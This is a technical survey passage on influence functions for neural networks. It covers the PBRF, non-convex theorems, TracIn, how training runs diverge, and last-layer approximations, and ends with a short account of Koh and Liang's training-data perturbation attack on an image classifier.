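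The earlier toy model, which predicts one number θ for every input, illustrates the replacement's effect. Its training values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, and their mean is 8. Suppose training stopped at θ̃ = 7 instead. The table gives the change in θ after removing one value, without damping.

| Value removed | Warm-start retraining | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
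| 6 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 20 | −2.0 | −3.25 | −2.6 |

Retraining without the 8 raises θ, because the run finishes the interrupted climb to the mean. The PBRF lowers θ slightly, because the 8 no longer pulls it up from 7. The two columns differ by 1.25 in every row, entirely because training was unfinished. If training had reached 8, the columns would be identical.

The non-convergence gap also disappears in logistic regression once training has converged. The outputs are linear in the parameters, so the slopes of the tangents that the divergence subtracts add up to the gradient of the training loss at θ̃. If the loss includes the L2 penalty, that gradient is zero, and the original and modified objectives differ only by a constant.

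### From the PBRF to the damped formula

The fourth change replaces the PBRF's objective with a simpler one that can be minimised in closed form:

1. Treat the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near θ̃, and the loss as quadratic in the outputs. D(θ) becomes ½(θ − θ̃)ᵀG(θ − θ̃), where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian.
2. Replace the loss on z with its tangent at θ̃, so that the second term becomes −(1/n) · ∇L(z, θ̃)ᵀ(θ − θ̃), apart from a constant.
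3. Set the gradient of the whole objective to zero, which gives (G + λI)(θ − θ̃) = (1/n) · ∇L(z, θ̃).
4. Solve for the parameter change and multiply it by the test gradient.

The result is

(1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ̃)ᵀ · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̃)

which is the influence estimate with damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the form in common use for networks.

The derivation also explains why G appears here instead of the full Hessian. The two differ by a remainder R, which is zero where the loss has zero slope with respect to the outputs. Subtracting the tangent gives the Bregman divergence zero slope at θ̃, so R is zero there. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applies the implicit function theorem to the PBRF itself and gets the same formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which is about modifying a language model's internal activations, describes the damped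 Gauss-Newton estimate as the exact influence for a different object rather than an approximation.

"Exact" refers to the slope at the moment z begins to lose weight. At θ̃ the curvature of the new objective is at least λ, so the theorem applies, but it doesn't establish how much weight z can lose before the linear approximation becomes inaccurate. Bae and colleagues assume that the objective is strongly convex and has a unique solution, but for a real network this can fail by the time z has lost its full weight of 1/n. In their experiments, the PBRF is simply the point the optimiser reaches after K/2 epochs from θ̃ at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

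The linearisation error is the part of the change that a linear approximation misses. Convexity does not guarantee that this error is zero, even in logistic regression. It stays small there because the curvature has a lower limit, the outputs are exactly linear in the parameters, and the removed weight is only 1/n. A deep network's outputs are not linear in its parameters, and its curvature has a lower limit only because of the damping.

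The solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian-vector product iteratively. In regularised logistic regression, all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive and none is very small, so solvers converge quickly, and for small models the inverse can be computed exactly. For their networks, Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 steps, averaged five repeats, and tuned its scaling until it converged. Using fewer steps would probably give a larger solver error than they found.

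### How large each source was

Bae and colleagues measured each difference as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
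| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The logistic regressions were trained to convergence on two small medical datasets with an L2 penalty of 0.01. All five differences rounded to zero on both datasets.

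The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are plain networks of fully connected layers. The two in the table each had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.9 million parameters, and were trained without weight decay on a tenth of the usual images. That is roughly 300 parameters per image, compared with half a parameter per image for Koh and Liang's digit network. On MNIST the warm-start gap varied widely, with a mean of 0.208 and a standard deviation of 0.732. Two smaller MLPs, trained to predict the strength of concrete and the energy use of buildings, showed the same pattern as the one on MNIST. Their warm-start and non-convergence gaps were similar in size, and the other three sources contributed very little.

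The autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, had eight layers. The four convolutional networks were trained on a tenth of MNIST and on all of CIFAR-10. The three gaps made up most of the discrepancy in every network, but their proportions varied. AlexNet's discrepancy on MNIST came almost entirely from the warm-start gap, while ResNet-20's was split about evenly among the three.

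The transformer was a two-layer language model trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. It overfitted after a few epochs, so training stopped after ten, and non-convergence became the largest source of the gap. It was also the only model in the table with a linearisation error clearly above zero, but linearisation error and solver error together still made up only about a twentieth of the sum of the five sources.

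A large warm-start gap is compatible with Basu and colleagues' finding that influence estimates correlated about equally well with both kinds of retraining. Two sets of results can correlate equally well with a third without being close to each other.

Distances in the outputs are a poor test of the estimates, and the correlations are a better one. Removing one example out of thousands barely moves the PBRF or its linear approximation, so the distance between them has to be small, even if the approximation misses most of the effect. The non-convergence gap can be large without changing a ranking of the examples, because extra training can move the outputs a long way while shifting every removal's result by the same amount, as in the toy model.

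### Correlations on MNIST

Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with the changes in test loss after cold-start retraining, after warm-start retraining, and under the PBRF. The table has one column per network.

| Estimates compared with | Correlation | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
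| Cold-start retraining | Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Warm-start retraining | Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm-start retraining | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF | Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, most of these figures are imprecise. If the removals are independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the MLP's Pearson correlations are roughly −0.80 to −0.14 for cold-start retraining, −0.25 to 0.60 for warm-start retraining, and 0.95 to 0.99 for the PBRF. The PBRF's advantage is too large to be due to chance. Warm-start retraining's advantage over cold-start is much less certain, and for VGG13 the order is reversed.

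The −0.55 is compatible with a true correlation near zero or slightly below it, as are two other reported values. An appendix gives −0.10 for an MLP on the same data, next to the same two warm-start figures, and a scatter plot in the conference version gives 0.03 for retraining an MLP. The −0.55 therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that the estimates point the wrong way.

Choosing examples at random also tends to lower the correlations with retraining, because their effects usually vary less than those of the top-ranked images Koh and Liang tested. LeNet's results against the PBRF suggest a related problem. Its Pearson correlation was 0.93 but its Spearman correlation was only 0.52, which would happen if the estimates tracked the PBRF closely for a few images with large effects and ordered the rest almost at random.

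Another experiment brought retraining closer to the estimates without using the Bregman divergence. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from θ̃, once on all the data and once without z, and added the difference between the two resulting sets of parameters to θ̃. For the MLP on MNIST, the Pearson correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.21 for ordinary warm-start retraining to 0.73. On FashionMNIST it rose from 0.05 to 0.69. (The estimates here used the full Hessian.)

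So a good part of the disagreement with warm-start retraining came from the extra training. The extra training must have changed some test losses more than others, because removing it raised the correlation, which a uniform shift would not have affected. The result is also some of the best evidence that the estimates carry information about real training, since both runs minimised the ordinary loss with the ordinary labels.

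### Width, depth and weight decay again

In experiments on MNIST, Bae and colleagues varied one property of the MLP at a time. Their conclusions differ in part from those Basu and colleagues reached in 2020, but the two groups measured different things. Basu and colleagues measured how well estimates correlated with the results of warm-start retraining, using highly ranked training examples and a test example with a high loss. Bae and colleagues measured the five distances when randomly chosen training examples were removed.

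On Iris, the correlation had fallen as the network got wider. Bae and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 8,192 units and found that the linearisation error fell as width increased, in line with earlier evidence that wide networks behave more linearly. Both findings can be right because the linearisation error is the distance from the estimate to the PBRF, and the result of retraining can move away from the PBRF while the estimate gets closer to it. The networks also differed a lot in scale, since the widest network on Iris had 50 units per layer.

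Basu and colleagues partly attributed the drop in correlation in deeper networks to rising curvature. Bae and colleagues tested depths from 1 to 15 and found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five sources. That counts against the curvature explanation, at least for these networks. It doesn't refute the drop in correlation, because the ranking can get worse while the distances stay the same if the effects being ranked get smaller.

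Both studies found that weight decay mostly helps. All five differences shrank as Bae and colleagues increased it, and they attribute this to the objective behaving more like a strictly convex one. But stronger weight decay also shrinks the effect of removing an example. If it cuts the effects to a tenth and the errors only to a fifth, the distances improve while the correlation gets worse. This may be why Basu and colleagues saw correlations fall again above a weight decay of 0.01 in their small MNIST network.

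The decomposition also helps explain their best result, the correlation of 0.97 on Iris. Warm-start retraining ruled out a warm-start gap, long training left little non-convergence, weight decay made damping unnecessary, and the exact inverse left no solver error. Only the linearisation error remained, and the network was tiny. Bae and colleagues object that people don't usually regularise networks strongly or train them to convergence.

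More damping lowers the solver and linearisation errors but widens the proximity gap, so an estimate can match the PBRF more closely while the PBRF moves further from the result of retraining. Removing more of the training data at once sharply increases the linearisation error and also widens the warm-start gap. The close agreement with the PBRF for single examples therefore can't be assumed for large groups.

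### Is the PBRF a useful target?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence estimates for networks are not inherently fragile and that they accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the result of retraining. The experiments support the second conclusion well, but a correlation with the PBRF can't show whether the PBRF is what a user wants to know.

They argue that the PBRF is useful because many applications don't depend on the exact result of retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked all the images by self-influence, the predicted change in an image's own loss if that image were removed. A mislabelled image tends to score highly because the network is unlikely to predict its label without training on it. The top 20% of the PBRF's ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, whereas a random 20% of the images would contain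 about 20% of them. Influence estimates closely followed the PBRF and were also much better than random inspection.

This shows that the PBRF contains useful information, but the test is modest. The only comparison was with random inspection, and sorting the images by their loss might also have found many of the wrong labels. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which shares the authors Bae and Grosse with this paper, is more cautious. It notes that the connection between tasks like this one and predicting the outcome of retraining is often unclear.

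The PBRF also helps researchers develop better algorithms by giving them something to measure against. Before 2022, a researcher who improved a solver had no good way to check the improvement on a network, because the mismatch with retraining hid it. Computing the PBRF takes one short optimisation per example and requires no change to how the network was trained. Later work has used it this way. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF rather than against the response of the original training objective, and *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to predict the effect of adding or deleting links in a graph.

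The obvious objection is that Bae and colleagues fitted the target to the estimator by altering the retraining problem to match each feature of the damped formula. Agreement for a small enough change of weight then follows from algebra. The correlation of 0.98 confirms that 1/n is small enough and that LiSSA converged, but it doesn't test whether the formula captures the effect of training data.

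A much cruder method is also accurate for its own target. Removing D(θ) from the PBRF's objective leaves a target whose linear approximation is the plain product of the two gradients, divided by nλ. This approximation ignores curvature altogether. Each damping value also defines its own PBRF, with its own accurate estimate. Choosing between these targets therefore requires a reason other than accuracy. The reason for choosing the PBRF is that it holds the other predictions steady while the loss on one example rises, which is at least a recognisable notion of what that example contributes.

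The choice of target can change which Hessian looks better. The Gauss-Newton Hessian is the correct curvature for the PBRF, and using the full Hessian slightly raised the solver error in Bae and colleagues' experiments. When Hong and colleagues measured success by retraining on subsets of the data, the full Hessian did better, especially early in training.

Retraining is clearly the relevant comparison for some purposes. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) describes the usual motivation as finding the examples responsible for a prediction, so that people can remove or edit them, retrain, and get a corrected model. The PBRF doesn't predict whether that will work, because it describes a model that has learned from an example and then partly unlearns it while keeping its other predictions in place. If the example helped the network form a feature early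 in training, the PBRF mostly preserves that feature, but a network trained from scratch without the example might never develop it.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which Bae and Grosse also co-wrote, concedes much of this. It checks its estimates against the PBRF but leaves open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest. It also predicts that influence estimates will miss strongly nonlinear phenomena, such as a global rearrangement of a model's internal representations. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, presents the PBRF as a way to formulate influence without unrealistic assumptions. This is mathematically accurate, but those assumptions were what connected the formula to retraining. By 2024, Bae and Grosse were calling that connection tenuous for networks, and they again used retrained models as the standard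 for judging their new method.

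## What remains true without convexity, 2023

Bae and colleagues explained influence estimates for networks by changing the quantity that the estimates are supposed to predict. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues kept the ordinary training loss. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), they examined the formula's assumptions and found that it doesn't need convexity. They argue that the real difficulty is that a small change to training can grow with every further step.

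### A theorem about nearby points

A stationary point of the training loss J is a point where its gradient is zero. It can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Let θ̃ be a stationary point with an invertible Hessian H. Schioppa and colleagues prove that if the weight of an example z is reduced by a small enough ε, the new loss J(θ) − εL(z, θ) has exactly one stationary point near θ̃. This point moves smoothly with ε, and its derivative with respect to ε at ε = 0 is H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̃), the same expression as in logistic regression.

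As in the derivation for logistic regression, the proof sets the gradient to zero for every ε and applies the implicit function theorem, which requires an invertible Hessian but not convexity. The Hessian's eigenvalues can be positive or negative, as long as none is zero. If all of them are positive, they stay positive for small ε, so the nearby stationary point is also a local minimum.

The full theorem doesn't require a stationary point. If training stopped where the average gradient is g, the theorem describes the nearby point at which the new loss also has gradient g. In the toy model with training values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, suppose again that training stopped at 7. Removing the 8 then moves this point by −0.25, the same change as under the PBRF. Without damping, the theorem's condition and the PBRF's are the same whenever the outputs are linear in the parameters.

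Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive a version for a different comparison, between continuing training with z and continuing without it. They replace the gradient of z with

∇L(z, θ̃) + ∇²L(z, θ̃) · Δ

where Δ is the predicted parameter change from further training on all the data. In the toy model Δ is 1, and for the value 8 the two terms are −1 and 1. The estimate is therefore zero, which is correct, because both runs would end at 8. The usual formula gives −0.2. Most methods, including the ones that Wei and colleagues tested, leave the extra term out.

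Removing a whole example may be a larger change than the theorem allows. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the slope of its loss near the trained value is θ² − 0.01. The loss has a local minimum at 0.1, where the curvature is 0.2. If removing an example adds 0.02 to the slope, the slope is positive everywhere and the minimum disappears. The formula still predicts a short move, from 0.1 to 0.

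The theorem also does not guarantee that retraining will reach the nearby stationary point, even if that point exists. Schioppa and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than the lack of convexity. A run from the original initialisation can end elsewhere, which causes the warm-start gap.

### A model with two weights

A very small non-convex model shows both what the theorem provides and what it leaves open. The model has two weights, a and b, and always predicts their product. There are two training examples, with targets 1 and 3, and the loss is the average of half the squared errors:

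J(a, b) = ½ [½(ab − 1)² + ½(ab − 3)²] = ½(ab − 2)² + ½

Every point on the curve ab = 2 is a minimum. The Hessian there has eigenvalue a² + b² in the direction (b, a) and eigenvalue zero along the curve, so it has no inverse.

Adding damping λ makes the inverse exist. The gradient of the example with target 3 is −(b, a) at any of these minima. To first order, the predicted change in the output when this example leaves is

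−½ · (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + λ)

| Minimum (a, b) | a² + b² | Predicted change, λ = 1 | Predicted change as λ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 1.41) | 4 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| (4, 0.5) | 16.25 | −0.47 | −0.50 |

The models at the three minima make identical predictions, but the damped influence estimate depends on which minimum training reached. Damping changes the estimate less where the curvature is greater.

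After retraining on the remaining target, the output is 1, so the true change is −1. Most of the estimate's shortfall arises because removing one of two examples halves the curvature, which the formula doesn't account for. Non-convexity doesn't cause this part of the error, since it also occurs in a convex model whose prediction is a single parameter θ, where the estimate is −0.5 and the true change is −1. The remaining 0.03 to 0.10 comes from the damping.

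With a larger training set that holds 1,000 copies of each target, removing a single 3 changes the output by −0.00050. The undamped formula is then almost exact, but with λ = 1 the estimates at the three minima are still 20%, 17% and 6% too small.

The point (0, 0) is also stationary. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so it is invertible and the theorem applies. Both examples have zero gradient at this point, so the influence estimate is zero. This is correct for the stationary point, which remains at (0, 0) after the 3 is removed. But the point is a saddle, and gradient descent with small steps reaches ab = 1 from every starting point except those with a = −b. A tiny nudge before retraining is therefore usually enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, although the estimate predicts no change.

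### Leaving out the flat directions

When the Hessian is singular, Schioppa and colleagues hold the parameters fixed in the directions with zero curvature and apply the theorem to the rest. This means splitting the training gradient into components along the Hessian's eigenvectors, dropping those whose eigenvalue is zero, and dividing each of the others by its eigenvalue, which is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the Hessian's pseudo-inverse. In the two-weight model, this gives −0.5 at every minimum, so the result no longer depends on which minimum training reaches.

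*TLXML* (2025) applies influence estimates to meta-learning (training a model to pick up new tasks quickly) and describes the same fix geometrically. With enough parameters, the minima form a surface, and the pseudo-inverse captures only movement perpendicular to it.

The repaired theorem is weaker than the original because the new point has zero slope only in directions where the parameters were free to move. If the missing example also had a slope along the surface of minima, retraining would continue in that direction, and the estimate would not include that movement. This can't happen in the two-weight model, because each example's gradient is perpendicular to the curve of minima.

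In real networks, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues usually cluster near zero without being exactly zero, and some are strongly negative. In the ResNet experiments of Schioppa and colleagues, the smallest eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was around 0.0001. Making every eigenvalue positive would take damping about 50,000 times as large, which would suppress nearly all the estimated parameter movement in the flatter directions.

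The theorem allows negative eigenvalues, but many solvers require positive ones. In tests by Schioppa and colleagues, estimates computed with conjugate gradients never had any predictive power. Estimates computed with the conjugate residual method, which does not require positive eigenvalues, had some. Someone who tried only conjugate gradients could have mistaken this numerical failure for a flaw in the formula.

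The 2023 paper recommends Arnoldi iteration for finding the directions worth keeping. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, which stretches it most in the directions of greatest curvature, and makes each result perpendicular to the earlier ones. A few dozen multiplications are enough to approximate the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach to save computation and used it on transformers with several hundred million parameters. In the 2023 experiments on correcting mistakes, 64 iterations gave 32 directions. Finding them took up to two hours, and scoring the whole training set then took minutes.

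However, keeping only the leading 32 directions drops not just the directions with zero curvature but also every direction with small but nonzero curvature, which the inverse Hessian amplifies most. An appendix to *Scaling Up Influence Functions* describes a test that used the smallest eigenvalues instead. It took about 50 times as long and was not competitive at retrieving the examples of interest.

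That result is for retrieval, so it may not apply to retraining. When Wang and colleagues kept only the steep directions, their estimates predicted the outcome of retraining much less accurately. The Arnoldi method makes the calculation stable, but the theorem doesn't justify discarding the moderately flat directions.

### TracIn and the exact recursion

The theorem does not account for how training gets from one set of parameters to another. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the training steps and needs no inverse Hessian. A training step on z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), so it lowers the test loss by about η times the dot product of the test and training gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions over all the steps that used z.

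*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the ideal form of TracIn assumes that each step uses a single example and that the optimiser has no momentum. The practical version adds up gradient products at a few saved checkpoints. Each extra checkpoint adds computation, so researchers often use only the last one, which reduces TracIn to a single product of two gradients.

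Schioppa and colleagues found an error in the reasoning behind TracIn. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, but the order of training steps matters. If z has less weight at one step, the parameters are slightly different at the next one, and so are all the gradients from then on. Let rₜ be the derivative of the parameters at step t with respect to the weight taken from z. Differentiating the update rule for gradient descent gives

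rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ + ηₜgₜ, starting from r₀ = 0

where ηₜ is the learning rate, Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss at step t, and gₜ is the gradient of z, or zero if the step didn't use z. The last term is the direct effect of the missing weight. The term −ηₜHₜrₜ describes how the curvature of the loss shrinks or enlarges the change that earlier steps have left behind. TracIn omits it.

The effect of the omitted term is clearest with one parameter. Suppose training continues from a stationary point where z has a gradient of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. The table gives rₜ after different numbers of steps.

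| Steps | TracIn | Exact, curvature 0.5 | Exact, curvature −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.85 | 20.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.99 | 261 |

When the curvature is 0.5, the exact derivative settles at 2, the value the influence formula gives by dividing the gradient by the curvature. TracIn's estimate is roughly right for the first few steps and then keeps growing.

When the curvature is −0.5, the theorem's formula gives −2, which correctly describes how the stationary point moves. The recursion is also correct, but it describes gradient descent, which moves in the opposite direction, away from the stationary point, at an increasing rate.

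To check the effect on a real network, Schioppa and colleagues retrained BERT, a pretrained language model, with extra weight on some examples. They predicted the new parameters with TracIn and with the exact recursion. TracIn was less accurate than the recursion for every extra weight except the smallest, 0.0001.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues later proved a version of the convergence in the table's middle column that does not assume convexity. If training converges to a local minimum and the learning rate decays suitably, the exact derivative approaches the pseudo-inverse formula, plus a possible component in the flat directions. The proof also assumes that the nonzero eigenvalues at the minima are bounded away from zero and that the gradient of z has no component in the flat directions. They expect the derivative to diverge at a saddle point.

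On a small regression task, predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two kinds of estimate rose to about 0.9 late in training. The flat component barely affected the predictions, because the gradient of the model's output was almost zero along the flat directions.

### How fast two training runs drift apart

An influence estimate is a first-order prediction, so it can only be accurate while the change in the parameters stays roughly proportional to ε. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper limit on that change. Let S be the sum of the learning rates of all the steps so far. Then

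distance between the two runs ≤ C · ε · S · (1 + exp(2AS))

C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move. In the proof's recursion, each step multiplies the existing distance by at most 1 + Aη and adds at most Cεη. Over many steps, the factors of 1 + Aη multiply to give an exponential.

They conclude that the change stops being proportional to ε as S grows, but the bound alone doesn't establish this. For any fixed number of steps, the bound is still proportional to ε, only with a very large constant. The bound also ignores the sign of the curvature. In the one-parameter example, with C = 1 and A = 0.5, the bound after 100 steps is about 220,000ε for both curvatures, while the actual distances are 1.99ε for the positive curvature and 261ε for the negative. An exponential bound can therefore hold for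 a convex model in which nothing diverges.

The experiments are better evidence. Schioppa and colleagues continued training a partly trained network with and without extra weight ε on a batch of 16 examples, keeping the data order and all other random choices the same. They did this for BERT on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In both cases the distance grew quickly at first and then more slowly, but still exponentially in S. For BERT, the exponential fit explained at least 90% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance during the slower phase.

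The fitted growth rates for BERT ranged from 30 to 130 per unit of S. At the learning rate of 0.00001 listed for training BERT, 1,000 steps would multiply the distance by between 1.3 and 3.7, so the growth is exponential but moderate over that many steps. More important, the rate depended on ε, which is direct evidence that the linear approximation was breaking down. If the distance were proportional to ε, every value of ε would give the same rate.

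Liu and Yang (2024) reply with a less pessimistic bound in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*. They prove that the derivative stays finite if the gradient of z keeps shrinking during training and the learning rate times the size of the Hessian eventually stays below 1. But the proof assumes that the factors I − ηH then stop enlarging changes, which is true only if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.5, each step multiplies a change in that direction by 1.05, although the product of the learning rate and the size of the curvature is only 0.05. The bound therefore holds for a run that has settled into a region without negative curvature, but it doesn't rule out divergence elsewhere.

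Liu and Yang also tested a logistic regression on MNIST. Across 100 training images, the error in the predicted parameters grew in proportion to the size of the image's gradient. This model is convex, so non-convexity did not cause the error, and some of the error that researchers find in networks could have the same origin.

The timing of a change also affects how much two runs diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, slightly altered the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then checked whether the loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of parameters, which would mean the networks had ended in different loss basins.

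For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, altering a single weight at the start of training sent the copies to different basins. The same alterations had a much smaller effect 0.5% of the way through. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the size of the initial weights still sent the copies to different basins. Reordering the units of one copy to match the other didn't remove the rise in loss, so the copies probably differed in more than the arrangement of their weights.

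Removing an example differs from altering a weight, but it also changes the parameters slightly, starting at the first training step that uses the example. These results are a good reason to expect influence estimates to predict cold-start retraining poorly and to work better late in training.

Kwok and colleagues also contradict part of the 2023 account, because the distance between their runs did not grow exponentially over training. But the distance was nearly the same for every size of alteration, which is even worse for a linear approximation. If an alteration ten times as large has the same effect, the derivative is little help in predicting the effect of either.

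Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialised ones, which should help influence estimates for fine-tuning. But on two of the language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version of BERT was the least stable.

### Does predictive power fade?

If runs drift apart, an estimate computed at one checkpoint should become less accurate as training continues. To test this, Schioppa and colleagues chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they continued training from the same checkpoint with less weight on that example, and compared the run with an unmodified one that used the same batches. At every step this gave 512 differences in test loss, which they correlated with the influence estimates from the starting checkpoint. They repeated the procedure 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet, with different examples.

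For BERT, the Pearson correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at only about 0.3 for TracIn and declined more slowly. T5, another pretrained language model, and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 also showed a peak followed by a decline. Neither starting from a later BERT checkpoint nor using three checkpoints for TracIn changed the pattern. The decline was slower with plain stochastic gradient descent than with the Adam optimiser.

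Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence estimates can predict the effect of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that testing them against full retraining is a mistake. Their experiment supports this conclusion for the estimates they used, but it has two limitations.

One caveat is the size of the change. In the experiments, a hundredth of the example's loss was subtracted from the loss of every batch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if the batch loss is an average, as is usual, this is 500 times the weight that one image has in training. Subtracting the loss also pushes the network to unlearn the image instead of just leaving it out. A linear approximation fails sooner for a larger change, so the correlations may have faded faster than they would for a real removal.

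The estimates also used gradients and curvature from the starting checkpoint, while the network kept changing, so a method that computes the derivative along the whole run might remain accurate for longer. The example itself may still matter after the estimates lose accuracy. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) reports that the influence of examples from the earliest phase of training drops sharply as training goes on but stays above that of later examples.

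Wei and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 and got a more mixed result. They continued training with and without an example, gave the removal its correct weight of 1/n, and averaged the effects over 100 random orders of the data. They used small networks for four tabular datasets, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and BERT for SST2. They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first.

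On the tabular data, plain gradient products agreed well with the results at first, but the agreement decayed with further training. For influence estimates that included curvature, agreement did not decay and in some cases improved, but it never reached the peak for gradient products within the amount of training tested. On CIFAR-10 and SST2, agreement was much lower for all methods.

The one-parameter recursion suggests why gradient products and influence estimates behave differently. In the first few steps, the parameters move along the gradient of the missing example, whatever the curvature. Later, if the curvature is positive, the movement approaches the inverse Hessian times that gradient. Gradient products should therefore do best early on and influence estimates later. Influence estimates do not have to fade, but the networks in which Wei and colleagues found stable agreement were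 small.

Averaging over random orders increased the agreement in every case, and the first 10 or 20 orders provided most of the gain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also call leave-one-out retraining noisy rather than broken. But noise can't explain the fading in the 2023 experiments, because those runs shared all their random choices.

### Correcting mistakes in a few steps

If influence estimates are accurate for a few steps, they should be useful for interventions that take only a few steps. Schioppa and colleagues tried to correct a network's mistakes on individual test examples. For each mistake, they used the Arnoldi method to find the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction. They relabeled these examples with the test example's correct label, then fine-tuned the network for up to 50 steps with extra weight on them. In a second version, they left the labels unchanged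 and fine-tuned on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction. As a baseline, they relabeled random training examples whose label matched the wrong prediction.

On SST2, both versions corrected far more mistakes than the baseline. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Fine-tuning on the opposing examples didn't work there, because only 54% of them had the test example's correct label. With two classes, an example that opposes the wrong label usually supports the right one, but with ten classes it may support any of the other nine. Schioppa and colleagues suspect that the gain on CIFAR-10 was small because of the low correlations they had found for the ResNet.

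Most labels in both datasets were already correct, so the procedure usually changed a prediction by giving training examples wrong labels. This shows that the estimates can identify examples whose relabeling efficiently changes a prediction, but not that those examples caused the mistake.

A small additional test came closer to that purpose. From a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, the researchers collected 14 misclassified comments, each paired with a highly ranked training comment that they judged to be mislabelled. Fine-tuning on the corrected training comment fixed the prediction after 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 steps when they shuffled the training comments among test comments with the same kind of mistake. Slightly more predictions on other comments also stayed the same with the original pairs (98.1%) than with the shuffled ones (96.3%).

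## Approximating a network by a logistic regression

Another way to recover the convex guarantees is to replace the network with a convex model and compute influence estimates for that model. The safest replacement freezes every layer except the last. Others cover the whole network but assume that its outputs are nearly linear in its parameters.

### Training only the last layer

When a classifier's earlier layers are frozen, training the last layer is exactly a logistic regression on the features those layers compute. With an L2 penalty, the error bounds for logistic regression apply in full. Rubinstein and Hopkins cite this kind of fine-tuning as a direct application of their convex results.

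Koh and Liang took this approach with Inception v3, a large pretrained image classifier. They froze all but its top layer and trained that layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine that classifies images by pixel distance. In the support vector machine, the training images closest to a test fish had the most influence, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly harmed it. In Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images for the test fish were dogs.

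They then used the estimates to attack the model. They made invisibly small changes to the pixels of a training image, in the direction that should most increase the loss on one test image, and retrained the top layer. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, altering one training image was enough to flip the prediction. Altering ten flipped the prediction for all but one of the 591. The attack is a practical check on the estimates because it works only if they correctly predict which way retraining will move the model.

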